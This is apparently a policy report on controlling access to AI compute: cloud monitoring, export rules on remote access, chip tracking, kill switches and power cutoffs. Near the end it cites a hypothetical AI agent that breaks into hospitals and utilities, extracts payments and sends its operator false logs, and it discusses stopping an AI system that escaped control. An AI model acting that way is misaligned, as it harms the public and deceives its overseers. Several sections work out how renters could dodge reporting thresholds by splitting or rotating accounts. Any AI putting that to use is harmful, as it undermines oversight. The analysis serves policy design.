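How much the provider can see depends on what it rents out. Some customers rent a service in which the provider runs the operating system. Others rent whole servers and install all the software themselves, so they could falsify the activity counters on the chips just as an owner could. But even these customers cannot falsify the data from the provider's power meters and network switches, or its billing records. This makes a rented cluster easier to monitor than a private one of the same size.

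### Estimating a workload from the bill

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell, without reading a customer's code or data, how much compute a job has used and what type of job it is, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model for its users). Providers already collect much of the necessary information to bill customers and keep their hardware working efficiently.

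Estimating the size of a job mostly means multiplying the chip-hours billed by the chips' speed. A renter who uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days is billed for 720,000 chip-hours. At the chips' full rated speed, that is 2.6×10^24 operations, which is the most the renter could have done. A well-run training job gets 4×10^14 useful operations per second from each chip, for a total of about 10^24. The maximum calculated from the bill alone is therefore within a factor of three of the likely total, and measuring how busy the chips were would narrow the range.

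A provider can identify the type of job from its pattern of use. A large training run keeps all its chips working on the same problem for weeks. Power use stays high, and the servers exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the outside world. A company serving a chatbot divides its chips into small groups that hardly communicate with one another, and its load rises and falls with its users' daily activity.

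These patterns are not always reliable. A customer could run pointless calculations at night to hide a daily cycle, and Heim and colleagues say researchers still need to make classification robust against such evasion. Training also looks more like inference than it used to, because developers now often improve a model by having it produce huge numbers of practice answers.

More importantly, a provider that classifies a workload correctly still learns little about whether it is dangerous. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A model for designing medicines might look the same in power and network records as one for designing toxins. A provider can notice that a customer is training a very large model, but it must then decide what to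 do based mostly on who the customer is. Government rules so far also depend mainly on the customer's identity.

Sometimes the provider and the customer are the same company. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover this internal use, because a company could otherwise avoid the duties by not listing itself as a customer. Even then, the check would be much weaker, because the company would be reporting on itself rather than on an unrelated customer.

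### How US law reached rented chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy H100s could lawfully rent thousands of them, because export regulations covered sending a chip to China but not letting someone in China use a chip in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, and confirmed it in 2014.

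In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. The proposal followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues wanted the records to include American customers working at the same scale, because a dangerous developer could just as well be American.

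President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal also relied on an older order about cyberattacks, so the revocation did not automatically end it. However, the Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

Congress has considered two other approaches. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. It had passed the House by mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, is much milder and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed "legal clarity"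 before they would report. If he is right, even providers that wanted to report misuse may not have done so.

The January 2026 BIS rule that allows case-by-case licences for some chips going to China also requires customer checks (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must vouch for its buyer, and the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

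This second set of checks will be hard to enforce. A Chinese cloud company would have to turn away Chinese customers because the US government objects to them. If it didn't, BIS could refuse its next licence, but American inspectors would have few chances to discover the violation.

In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply companies whose ultimate parent was in an embargoed country. But it said that genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

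### What is in force in December 2026

The November rule goes much further, although it still regulates the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports the chips, or later transfers them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to rent out the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. In Wiley Rein's view, this narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without abolishing it.

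Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the rule harder to avoid:

- It covers a change of use. A data center in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.
- It applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original sale. If the second buyer started a rental business, the rule would cover it too.
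- It adds together "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a single system. An operator therefore cannot escape by dividing a customer between two of its buildings.

The rule also requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In practice, any foreign data center that might have Chinese customers needs know-your-customer checks.

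Providers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government's power comes from its control over chip exports. It can stop the company that runs an account in Johor from buying more American chips, but it cannot close the account itself.

| Measure | What it means for cloud providers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
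|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | American providers would identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Apparently never made final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls would cover remote access directly | Passed by the House, not law |
| Export rule, January 2026 | Chinese companies that receive licensed chips must screen remote users | In force |
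| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced, not law |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centers need licensed chips to rent large amounts of compute to companies from embargoed countries | In force, with 90 days for existing providers |

No measure in force requires an ordinary American provider to identify every customer who rents a large cluster. If a company with a French parent rented 1,000 chips, no US rule would make the provider ask what they were for. Because the current rules are export controls, they address the risk that China will gain an advantage but do little about a dangerous project run by a company from a permitted country.

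### What a large training run would cost to rent

A rule meant to catch dangerous projects wherever they come from would probably need a threshold based on compute. Consider a training run of 10^26 operations. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second, it needs

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. This is 289 days on 10,000 H100s and nearly eight years on the renter's 1,000.

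*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives a price of $2.73 an hour for an H100 on a rental marketplace in October 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $190 million. The customer could probably negotiate a discount, but any provider would notice an order that large.

The developer could try to look like several smaller customers. Suppose that each provider has to report any customer whose total use reaches a certain threshold, and that the developer opens accounts in different names and keeps each of them just below it. To finish in 289 days with all the accounts working at once, the developer would need:

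| Reporting threshold | Rental cost at the threshold | Accounts needed to stay below it | H100s per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | $190 million | 2 | 5,000 |
| 10^25 operations | $19 million | 11 | 909 |
| 10^24 operations | $1.9 million | 101 | 99 |
| 10^23 operations | $190,000 | 1,001 | 10 |

A threshold equal to the size of the run is almost useless, because two accounts are enough to evade it. Evading a threshold of 10^23 would take more than 1,000 fake customers, but the government would also receive reports on every start-up and university laboratory that spent $190,000. A threshold of around 10^24 or 10^25 seems more sensible, because few innocent customers spend millions of dollars on a single project, and filling in a form would be a small burden for those that do.

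### What splitting the run costs technically

If all the accounts are with one provider, splitting the training run among them barely slows it down, but the split is fairly easy to detect. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so the provider would see 11 supposedly unrelated companies sending one another enormous amounts of data and pausing at the same moments. The provider could then treat them as one customer.

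Using a different provider for each account hides the total from all of them, but the results must then travel between data centers. To have 10,000 chips while staying below the November rule's limit, which is equivalent to 758 H100s at each site, the developer would need 14 sites. Suppose the run consists of a million steps, each taking 25 seconds on 10,000 chips.

After each step, the sites have to combine their corrections to the model. A trillion-parameter model has 2,000 gigabytes of corrections at two bytes each. With a standard method, each of the 14 sites sends and receives about 3,700 gigabytes. This takes almost five minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, while the chips sit idle. The run would take about ten years, compared with ten and a half years on 758 chips at a single site.

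A better plan is to let each site work alone for 100 steps before combining the results. The chips then spend most of their time calculating, and the run takes 324 days, only 12% longer than on one cluster. But the sites' versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, so each step may improve the model less. As of mid-2026, nobody had made such a method work near frontier scale, so the developer would risk $190 million on it.

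Smaller accounts make this harder still. With the running totals that training requires, a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 16,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s, so an account with 99 chips could not hold a complete copy. Several providers would have to share each copy and exchange data many times within every step, which would be far too slow over ordinary connections.

Legitimate companies are working on the same problem. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect clusters of more than 100,000 chips across regions, because limits on power and cooling are pushing them beyond single data centers. A customer secretly using 14 providers could not order such a network without attracting attention. But training methods that tolerate slow connections would help that customer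 too, so splitting a training run across providers will probably become cheaper.

Today, a developer could also get around some thresholds with almost no delay by using the 11 providers in turn instead of all at once. It could use 10,000 chips at one provider for 26 days, then move to the next, so that each provider would run fewer than 10^25 operations. Copying 16,000 gigabytes takes about 21 minutes over the same link, so ten moves would add less than four hours, plus the time to set up the software at each new provider.

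A limit on the number of chips in use at one time, such as the one in the November rule, catches this because each provider has a customer with 10,000 chips. But a limit on chips alone misses a customer who uses a few hundred for years. A good reporting rule would therefore count both the chips in use at one time and the total use over time. Providers would send their reports to one office, which could add them up but would still need to know that the 11 customers were really one.

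### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centers

Chinese companies have rented restricted chips abroad on a large scale, and before November 2026 they usually had no need to hide it. Unable to import advanced chips since 2022, they reportedly leased computing power in Southeast Asia instead (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of the new rule. This is one anonymous person's guess, but it gives an idea of how much of the planned construction may have depended on Chinese customers.

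US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, over suspected chip diversion. According to ABC News, the company also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The rentals are separate from the suspected smuggling, and a location check would not reveal them.

The best-known case of a chain of intermediaries involves Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian firm, operated NVIDIA chips for Alibaba in a data center belonging to YTL, another Malaysian company. Speedmatrix is one of six companies that the US government blacklisted along with Megaspeed on 24 November.

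NVIDIA had already begun to limit such rentals itself. In early November, it was requiring partners abroad to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A quota like this protects NVIDIA from the accusation that a partner is a front, but a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. The government's limit, which came a week later, was equivalent to 758 H100s per data center.

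The new rule seems to have affected the market before BIS enforced it against anyone. The day after the announcement, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that NVIDIA had told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. Banks and funds then slowed or paused financing for data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that this affected four loans worth $7.8 billion, though nobody had reported a canceled deal. Lenders are useful enforcers because a bank that expects to wait years for repayment has a strong reason to ask who the tenants will be.

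### Shell companies, resellers and marketplaces

Large rentals to Chinese companies now need a licence, which gives those companies a reason to hide who they are. A company could have a local agent register a new firm in Singapore and open an account in the firm's name. The provider would see a Singaporean customer with valid documents. Finding a director for the firm should be no harder than finding Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals for Russia.

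Shell companies are harder to disguise when the contracts are large. If 11 of them split the cost of a $190 million training run equally, each would pay about $17 million. A provider can ask why a company founded last month has that much money, who its engineers are and what it plans to train. The payments also pass through banks, which must check their customers too. These checks are not conclusive, because a well-funded start-up can look much the same.

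Users can evade a careful provider's checks more easily by renting through a chain of resellers. In the Johor case, YTL could have checked Speedmatrix thoroughly and found a real Malaysian company with real chips. Alibaba's name would have appeared only in Speedmatrix's records. Contracts can require every company in the chain to identify its own customers, but any of them could lie. Network records might help. If most of a Malaysian customer's logins come from Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, the provider should ask why, although users can hide their location with a VPN.

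Small providers have less money for such investigations. Suppose a proper check of a company's owners costs $2,000. That is trivial next to the roughly $24 million a year that a customer pays for 1,000 H100s at $2.73 an hour, but it is more than half of what someone pays to rent eight chips for a week, which is less than $3,700. Marketplaces that rent out other people's machines by the hour depend on these small customers and cannot check them all this way.

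Exempting small rentals is reasonable for training, since a few chips at a time in scattered places are poorly suited to a frontier run. It makes less sense if the danger comes from running an existing model. Twenty-five H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model, and they rent for about $1,600 a day. If someone had published or stolen a dangerous model of that size, a customer could use it undetected because the rental would fall below a threshold designed for training.

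### Providers in other countries

The US can compel an American cloud company by law, but it needs a foreign provider or that provider's government to cooperate. Malaysia has cooperated so far. Its trade minister said on 18 November that data-center operators should follow the new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and the six related companies, the Malaysian government had its investment agency tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

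Malaysia has good reasons to cooperate. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021, most of which would be worth much less without American chips. The US government has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The threat is weaker against a provider that doesn't need more American chips. A cloud company in China that rents out smuggled H100s has already lost legal access to new ones and answers to a government that opposes the controls. A company that rents out only Chinese-made chips may never have needed an American supplier. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which suggests that Chinese customers could rent substantial compute at home if the chips' owners were willing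 to rent them out. Heim and colleagues consider cooperation among many countries essential because strict rules in one place may send developers to another.

However, a developer that would prefer Google Cloud is worse off with another provider, even if it finds 1,000 chips there. Other providers may have older chips, less experience with large clusters or higher prices, and some may be willing to copy a customer's model.

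### How quickly access can end

Despite these weaknesses, an account gives a supplier more immediate control than anything except a renewable licence. A monthly licence would let the direct buyer keep working for up to 29 days after a refusal, and withholding updates or repairs would take years to have much effect. A provider can suspend the renter within minutes. In that time, the renter's 1,000 chips would do around 10^20 operations, a millionth of the example training run. Suspension needs no new hardware and no cooperation from the renter, who has no chips to hide and nothing to reverse-engineer.

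A suspended renter can open an account elsewhere. If it has kept a recent copy of its partly trained model, it can resume training once it finds 1,000 available chips, which may take days or months depending on the market. Suspension therefore works best if other providers learn about it. Malaysia tried to achieve this by sending all its data-center operators a notice naming seven companies, but the people behind a listed company can register another. A shared list would be more useful if it also named the companies' owners and directors.

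In practice, deciding to act is the slow part. According to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ABC News, the Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. During those 17 months, Megaspeed could still serve customers with the chips it already had. In that time, a customer with 10,000 H100s could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations and most of another.

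The speed of suspension also makes mistakes more damaging. A wrongly suspended renter immediately loses all its computing, worth about $65,000 a day at the marketplace price, and may have users who depend on its service. The provider can restore the account as quickly as it closed it, so the total harm depends on how soon somebody reviews the case. If a large customer has no history of trouble, the provider could first stop it from adding chips and ask for an explanation within a day. In that day the renter would do about 3.5×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a large training run.

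## Who may order a refusal, and what that power costs

A cloud provider that closes the renter's account gives up about $24 million a year, so it may not act until the law forces it to. A server maker with a valuable customer is in the same position. A government that wants refusals therefore needs the legal power to order them, and it will sometimes order some by mistake.

### What export law already forbids

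US export rules already make suppliers refuse some customers. General Prohibition Ten makes it illegal to sell, buy, store, use or "otherwise service" an item covered by the rules if you know somebody has exported or transferred it illegally. A server maker that knew the second buyer's H100s were diverted would break this rule by repairing them or sending firmware for them. Each deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

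The regulations define knowledge broadly enough to include awareness that something is very likely, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. If the maker sold a server to a company in Singapore and then receives a warranty claim for it from Shenzhen, it can't protect itself by asking no questions. But the rule doesn't require anyone to look for diverted chips, so it has no effect until something arouses suspicion.

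The prohibition also applies abroad, so on paper it covers the workshops in Shenzhen that repair smuggled H100s. But US officials can't inspect those workshops, which already manage without NVIDIA's support.

Drivers are harder to control legally because the regulations mostly exempt widely disseminated software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog cites section 734.7 for this exemption. NVIDIA's data-center driver probably qualifies in large part, since anyone can download it and pass on the Linux version. Encryption complicates this, because some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code is also public, and the H100's confidential computing mode relies on encryption. Circuit-board firmware that NVIDIA keeps behind a customer login does not qualify for the exemption.

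Even an exempt driver could be part of an illegal service, because General Prohibition Ten concerns the chip that runs it. An NVIDIA engineer who installed the public driver on a cluster known to be smuggled would probably break the rule. NVIDIA probably does not break it by posting the same file on its website, because it doesn't know which chips will use it. To deny drivers to particular owners, the government would first have to get NVIDIA to stop publishing them, and the export rules probably don't give BIS the power to order that.

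Export law also does little to restrain a lawful owner in the United States. If an American company buys chips directly and plans a dangerous training run, General Prohibition Ten does not apply, because nobody has exported the chips. A separate rule forbids Americans to help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons, even with goods that need no licence, but it applies only if the supplier knows about the weapon. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover most other dangerous projects at home.

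### Laws that require a supplier to keep serving

A supplier that refuses to serve a customer can break other laws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, requires makers of digital products to provide free fixes for security flaws, normally for at least five years. Fines for breaking its main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

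The act mostly exempts products put on the European market before that date, so it would not protect a European owner of today's H100s. The conflict would arise with newer chips. If a German company bought 1,000 chips in 2028 and the US government told NVIDIA to withhold their security fixes in 2030, NVIDIA would have to break either American or European law. It could avoid most of the problem by still posting security fixes publicly.

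Consumer law helps gamers more than data centers because it protects people who buy things for personal use. In the EU, a shop must normally put right a defective product for two years, and buyers of goods containing software are entitled to security updates for as long as they can reasonably expect them. In the United States, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act restricts sellers from making a warranty depend on the use of their own paid repair service. The direct buyer, which bought 125 servers for business, must rely mainly on its contract, and suppliers often write contracts that excuse them from doing anything export law forbids.

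China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 targets this kind of refusal by letting Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A server maker with a Chinese subsidiary could therefore face prosecution in the United States for repairing a smuggled server and a lawsuit in China for refusing to repair it.

### The Chip Security Act

General Prohibition Ten applies only when a supplier knows about a diversion, and the Chip Security Act is meant to provide that knowledge. The bill, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with a slower timetable in March 2026. On 28 June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

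Huizenga's text covers chips for data centers that someone exports or later transfers abroad. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted it to a forbidden destination. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The department could choose among:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered or other trusted company that all the chips are accounted for
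- pings from a landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would cover resales, which suppliers' own records miss. If the second buyer appeared in the government's record, a server maker could identify that buyer before approving a repair.

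The deadlines are long:

| Deadline | What the Department of Commerce does | Date if the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publishes draft rules | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issues final rules and requires the mechanisms | End of 2027 |
| Two years | Assesses whether to require stronger mechanisms | End of 2028 |
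| Two years after that assessment | Last date to require those stronger mechanisms | End of 2030 |

If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the compute in use at the end of 2027 will come from chips sold during the first year's wait.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these delays and to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case support her point about inspections.

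The bill has also become less demanding. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's text requires it only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations. If the department recommended only annual inspections, for example, carrying them out could satisfy the law. The department could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, provided it gave Congress a detailed analysis 30 days beforehand.

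By mid-July, Senate leaders planned to include the act in their version of the defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026, a republished news report). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and he gave it on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the combined bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long. It includes new duties for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

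The industry's main technical objection, that tracking may be infeasible, has weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised it in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA told him privately that tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives never put this assurance in writing. NVIDIA's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software is better evidence than a private remark, though it does not show that the software would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

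### Finding chips without switching them off

Under a clause in Huizenga's text, nothing in the act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. In their account of the December bill, Shepardson and Freifeld mention the tracking of chips but no power to disable them.

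The clause keeps the act from ordering the department to require kill switches, but it does not forbid the department from requiring them under other powers, which another clause preserves. The two-year assessment must also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which could include a renewable licence. A future administration that wanted such a licence could argue that the act permits one, and chip companies could argue in court that Congress plainly did not intend to permit it.

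Identifying a diverted chip would have consequences even if nobody could disable it. Once the department told NVIDIA and the server maker that the second buyer's chips had been diverted, General Prohibition Ten would forbid both companies to repair them. Together, the two laws would force the companies to refuse service, but the refusal would take effect slowly because few chips fail each year.

Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. The licences would be verified before a chip could connect, as in the similar green-light proposal of 2023. The bill would give the government power over chips already in their owners' hands, so the objections to kill switches apply to it much more strongly than to the Chip Security Act.

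### The order that shut off two AI models

The US government has already compelled one sudden refusal, although it concerned AI models, not chips. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone.

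Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Given this power, the premise about compulsion seems fairly safe for large American companies, which tend to comply with an order before disputing it. But Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law.

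The episode also shows how much harm a refusal can do when a supplier can't tell its customers apart. Suppose one user in a million was planning a serious cyberattack with the models, and losing access stopped half of these users. The order would then be justified only if a case of misuse were about two million times as bad as an innocent user's loss. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the order hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks, and angered Europeans. The government lifted it after several weeks. A driver cutoff would cause the same problem if it could not distinguish smugglers from legitimate users such as hospitals.

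### Attackers and accidents

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against kill switches in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government device of the 1990s that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the officials' access.

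Attackers capturing a control is a real danger, although Clipper is a better example of users escaping one. If each chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 cost their owners about $480 million a day. Anyone who could stop them all at once could demand an enormous ransom. An accident could do nearly as much damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

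A well-designed control need not include an "off" command. A location ping, for example, only measures where a chip is. With renewable licences, someone who stole the signing key could keep chips running but couldn't stop them. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to block new licences and wait for the existing ones to expire. If monthly licences expired evenly over 29 days and the licensing service failed for three days, about a tenth of the chips would stop. If owners renewed a week early, almost none would stop.

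This reply is stronger for the licence itself than for the software around it. Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could write an update that damaged chips, and a law that made owners install firmware quickly would help the thief spread it. That risk already exists because NVIDIA signs firmware today. A compulsory licence check would increase it by adding code to every chip and giving attackers more reason to look for flaws.

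### Distrust abroad

Chinese regulators reacted to the possibility of a kill switch before any law required one. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to meet the export rules for China. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that NVIDIA could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such back door, and Reber's post appeared within days.

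Lost sales from distrust can cost a supplier far more than the control itself. If tracking costs $10 per chip, as the early IAPS estimate implies, NVIDIA would spend $40,000 to track 4,000 chips. It would lose the same amount in revenue if distrust led to one lost $40,000 sale in every 4,000.

NVIDIA has little revenue left to lose in China, though. Faisal reports that it has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, less than 3% of its total revenue. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to favor Chinese chips, so a promise never to build a kill switch would probably not win the market back.

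The objection is stronger for friendly countries. A European bank might accept a chip that reports its location but worry about one that needs a monthly signature from Washington. It could point to the Anthropic order and the interruption of Ukraine's Starshield service. A government could reassure such buyers by publishing the mechanism's code, letting outsiders test it and giving an allied government one of the signing keys. Those measures would show buyers what the mechanism can do, though they would not guarantee how a future president would use it.

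### Rival chips

A customer who wants to avoid these controls would need chips from a non-American designer, because the same law covers every American one, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google. The main alternative is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, whose Ascend chips also run AI models.

Huawei's difficulty is making enough AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought more than twice that number of American chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the computing power of NVIDIA's. Huawei can sell nearly all of its chips in China, so it cannot yet supply the many foreign data centers that might want to leave NVIDIA.

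The US government is also trying to close off this alternative. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate General Prohibition Ten because Huawei had probably made them with American technology in breach of the rules. The MATCH Act, another part of the December defense bill, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Faisal reports that negotiators softened a ban on servicing into a requirement that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, get US permission to service restricted tools in China. Restricting this servicing is a more powerful form of the repair lever because chip factories depend on the machines' makers for regular maintenance and specialized parts.

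The objection still stands. Controls that customers tolerate while Huawei is small would drive some of them to Huawei as it grew, and American suppliers could no longer refuse those who had left. Huizenga's text provides for this by requiring an annual review of foreign chips' competitiveness, which seems sensible for a tracking rule. But a government that relied on a licence to prevent disasters would find it much harder to drop the licence when a competitor improved.

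### Bystanders and owners

Withholding security fixes can harm people other than the refused customer. If hackers break into that customer's servers, they can steal its clients' data or use the machines to attack others. Microsoft faced a similar choice in 2005, when it began checking whether copies of Windows were genuine. It withheld some extras from users of pirated copies but still let them receive critical security updates automatically, because infected computers endanger other internet users.

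A chip supplier could follow the same policy at little cost. General Prohibition Ten is an obstacle if the supplier knows it is servicing a diverted chip. BIS can authorize dealings that the rule otherwise forbids, and could do so in advance for all security fixes.

Owners also object that a machine they have paid for should do what they want. A Polish case shows how a supplier might abuse a hidden lock. In December 2023, security researchers reported that trains made by Newag contained code that disabled them after they had stood for some time at certain locations, including rival companies' repair workshops. Newag denied responsibility. A secret geofence put in AI chips to stop smuggling could likewise penalize owners for using independent repairers, and the repairers would be the first to suffer.

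Locks can also protect owners. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, but the thieves found that someone had locked the machines remotely, CNN reported. Whether a lock protects or harms an owner depends on who controls it and whether the buyer knew about it. A law could require suppliers to disclose any lock before the sale and forbid its use in commercial disputes. Huizenga's text avoids most of the problem by excluding gaming hardware and chips in the United States.

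### Cutting the electricity instead

Every AI chip needs electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly if an AI system escaped its operator's control.

In one proposal, disconnecting a data center from the grid is the last of six steps. Before that, someone can monitor the system, revoke its passwords and network access, shut down the model, have the data center's operator stop the machines, or force network companies to disconnect the site. Cutting the power makes most sense for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In one of the proposal's scenarios, a firm runs an AI agent for cyber operations in rented data center space. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and extracts payments disguised as consulting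 fees, while sending the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over those machines.

Officials would first have to find the right building, which can be hard because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. They would probably then need a court order, which takes time. Backup power could also keep a data center running after it loses its grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running this way.

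With diesel generators, the direct buyer could keep its chips running for three days after its power was cut. Its 1,000 chips draw up to 700 kilowatts, and the whole site might draw 1,500 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Three days at that load takes 108,000 kilowatt-hours. A diesel generator produces about four kilowatt-hours per liter, so the buyer would need 27,000 liters, or roughly one large tanker truck. In that time its chips could do 10^23 operations, about as many as the smallest licence considered earlier would allow. Cutting the power could also shut down other tenants in the building, whereas a supplier can refuse a single customer.

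Unlike withholding updates, repairs or licences, cutting off electricity works on any chip, including a smuggled one with old firmware and no warranty, if the government controls the territory and knows where the chip is. American officials can't order a utility in Malaysia to cut the power, but they can influence what NVIDIA supplies there. In an emergency at home, an order to the data center's operator would usually be faster and more precise than cutting off electricity or NVIDIA's support.

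### Who decides, and on what grounds

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The Anthropic order had the opposite problem, because the company carried it out within hours but the government had published no standard for issuing it.

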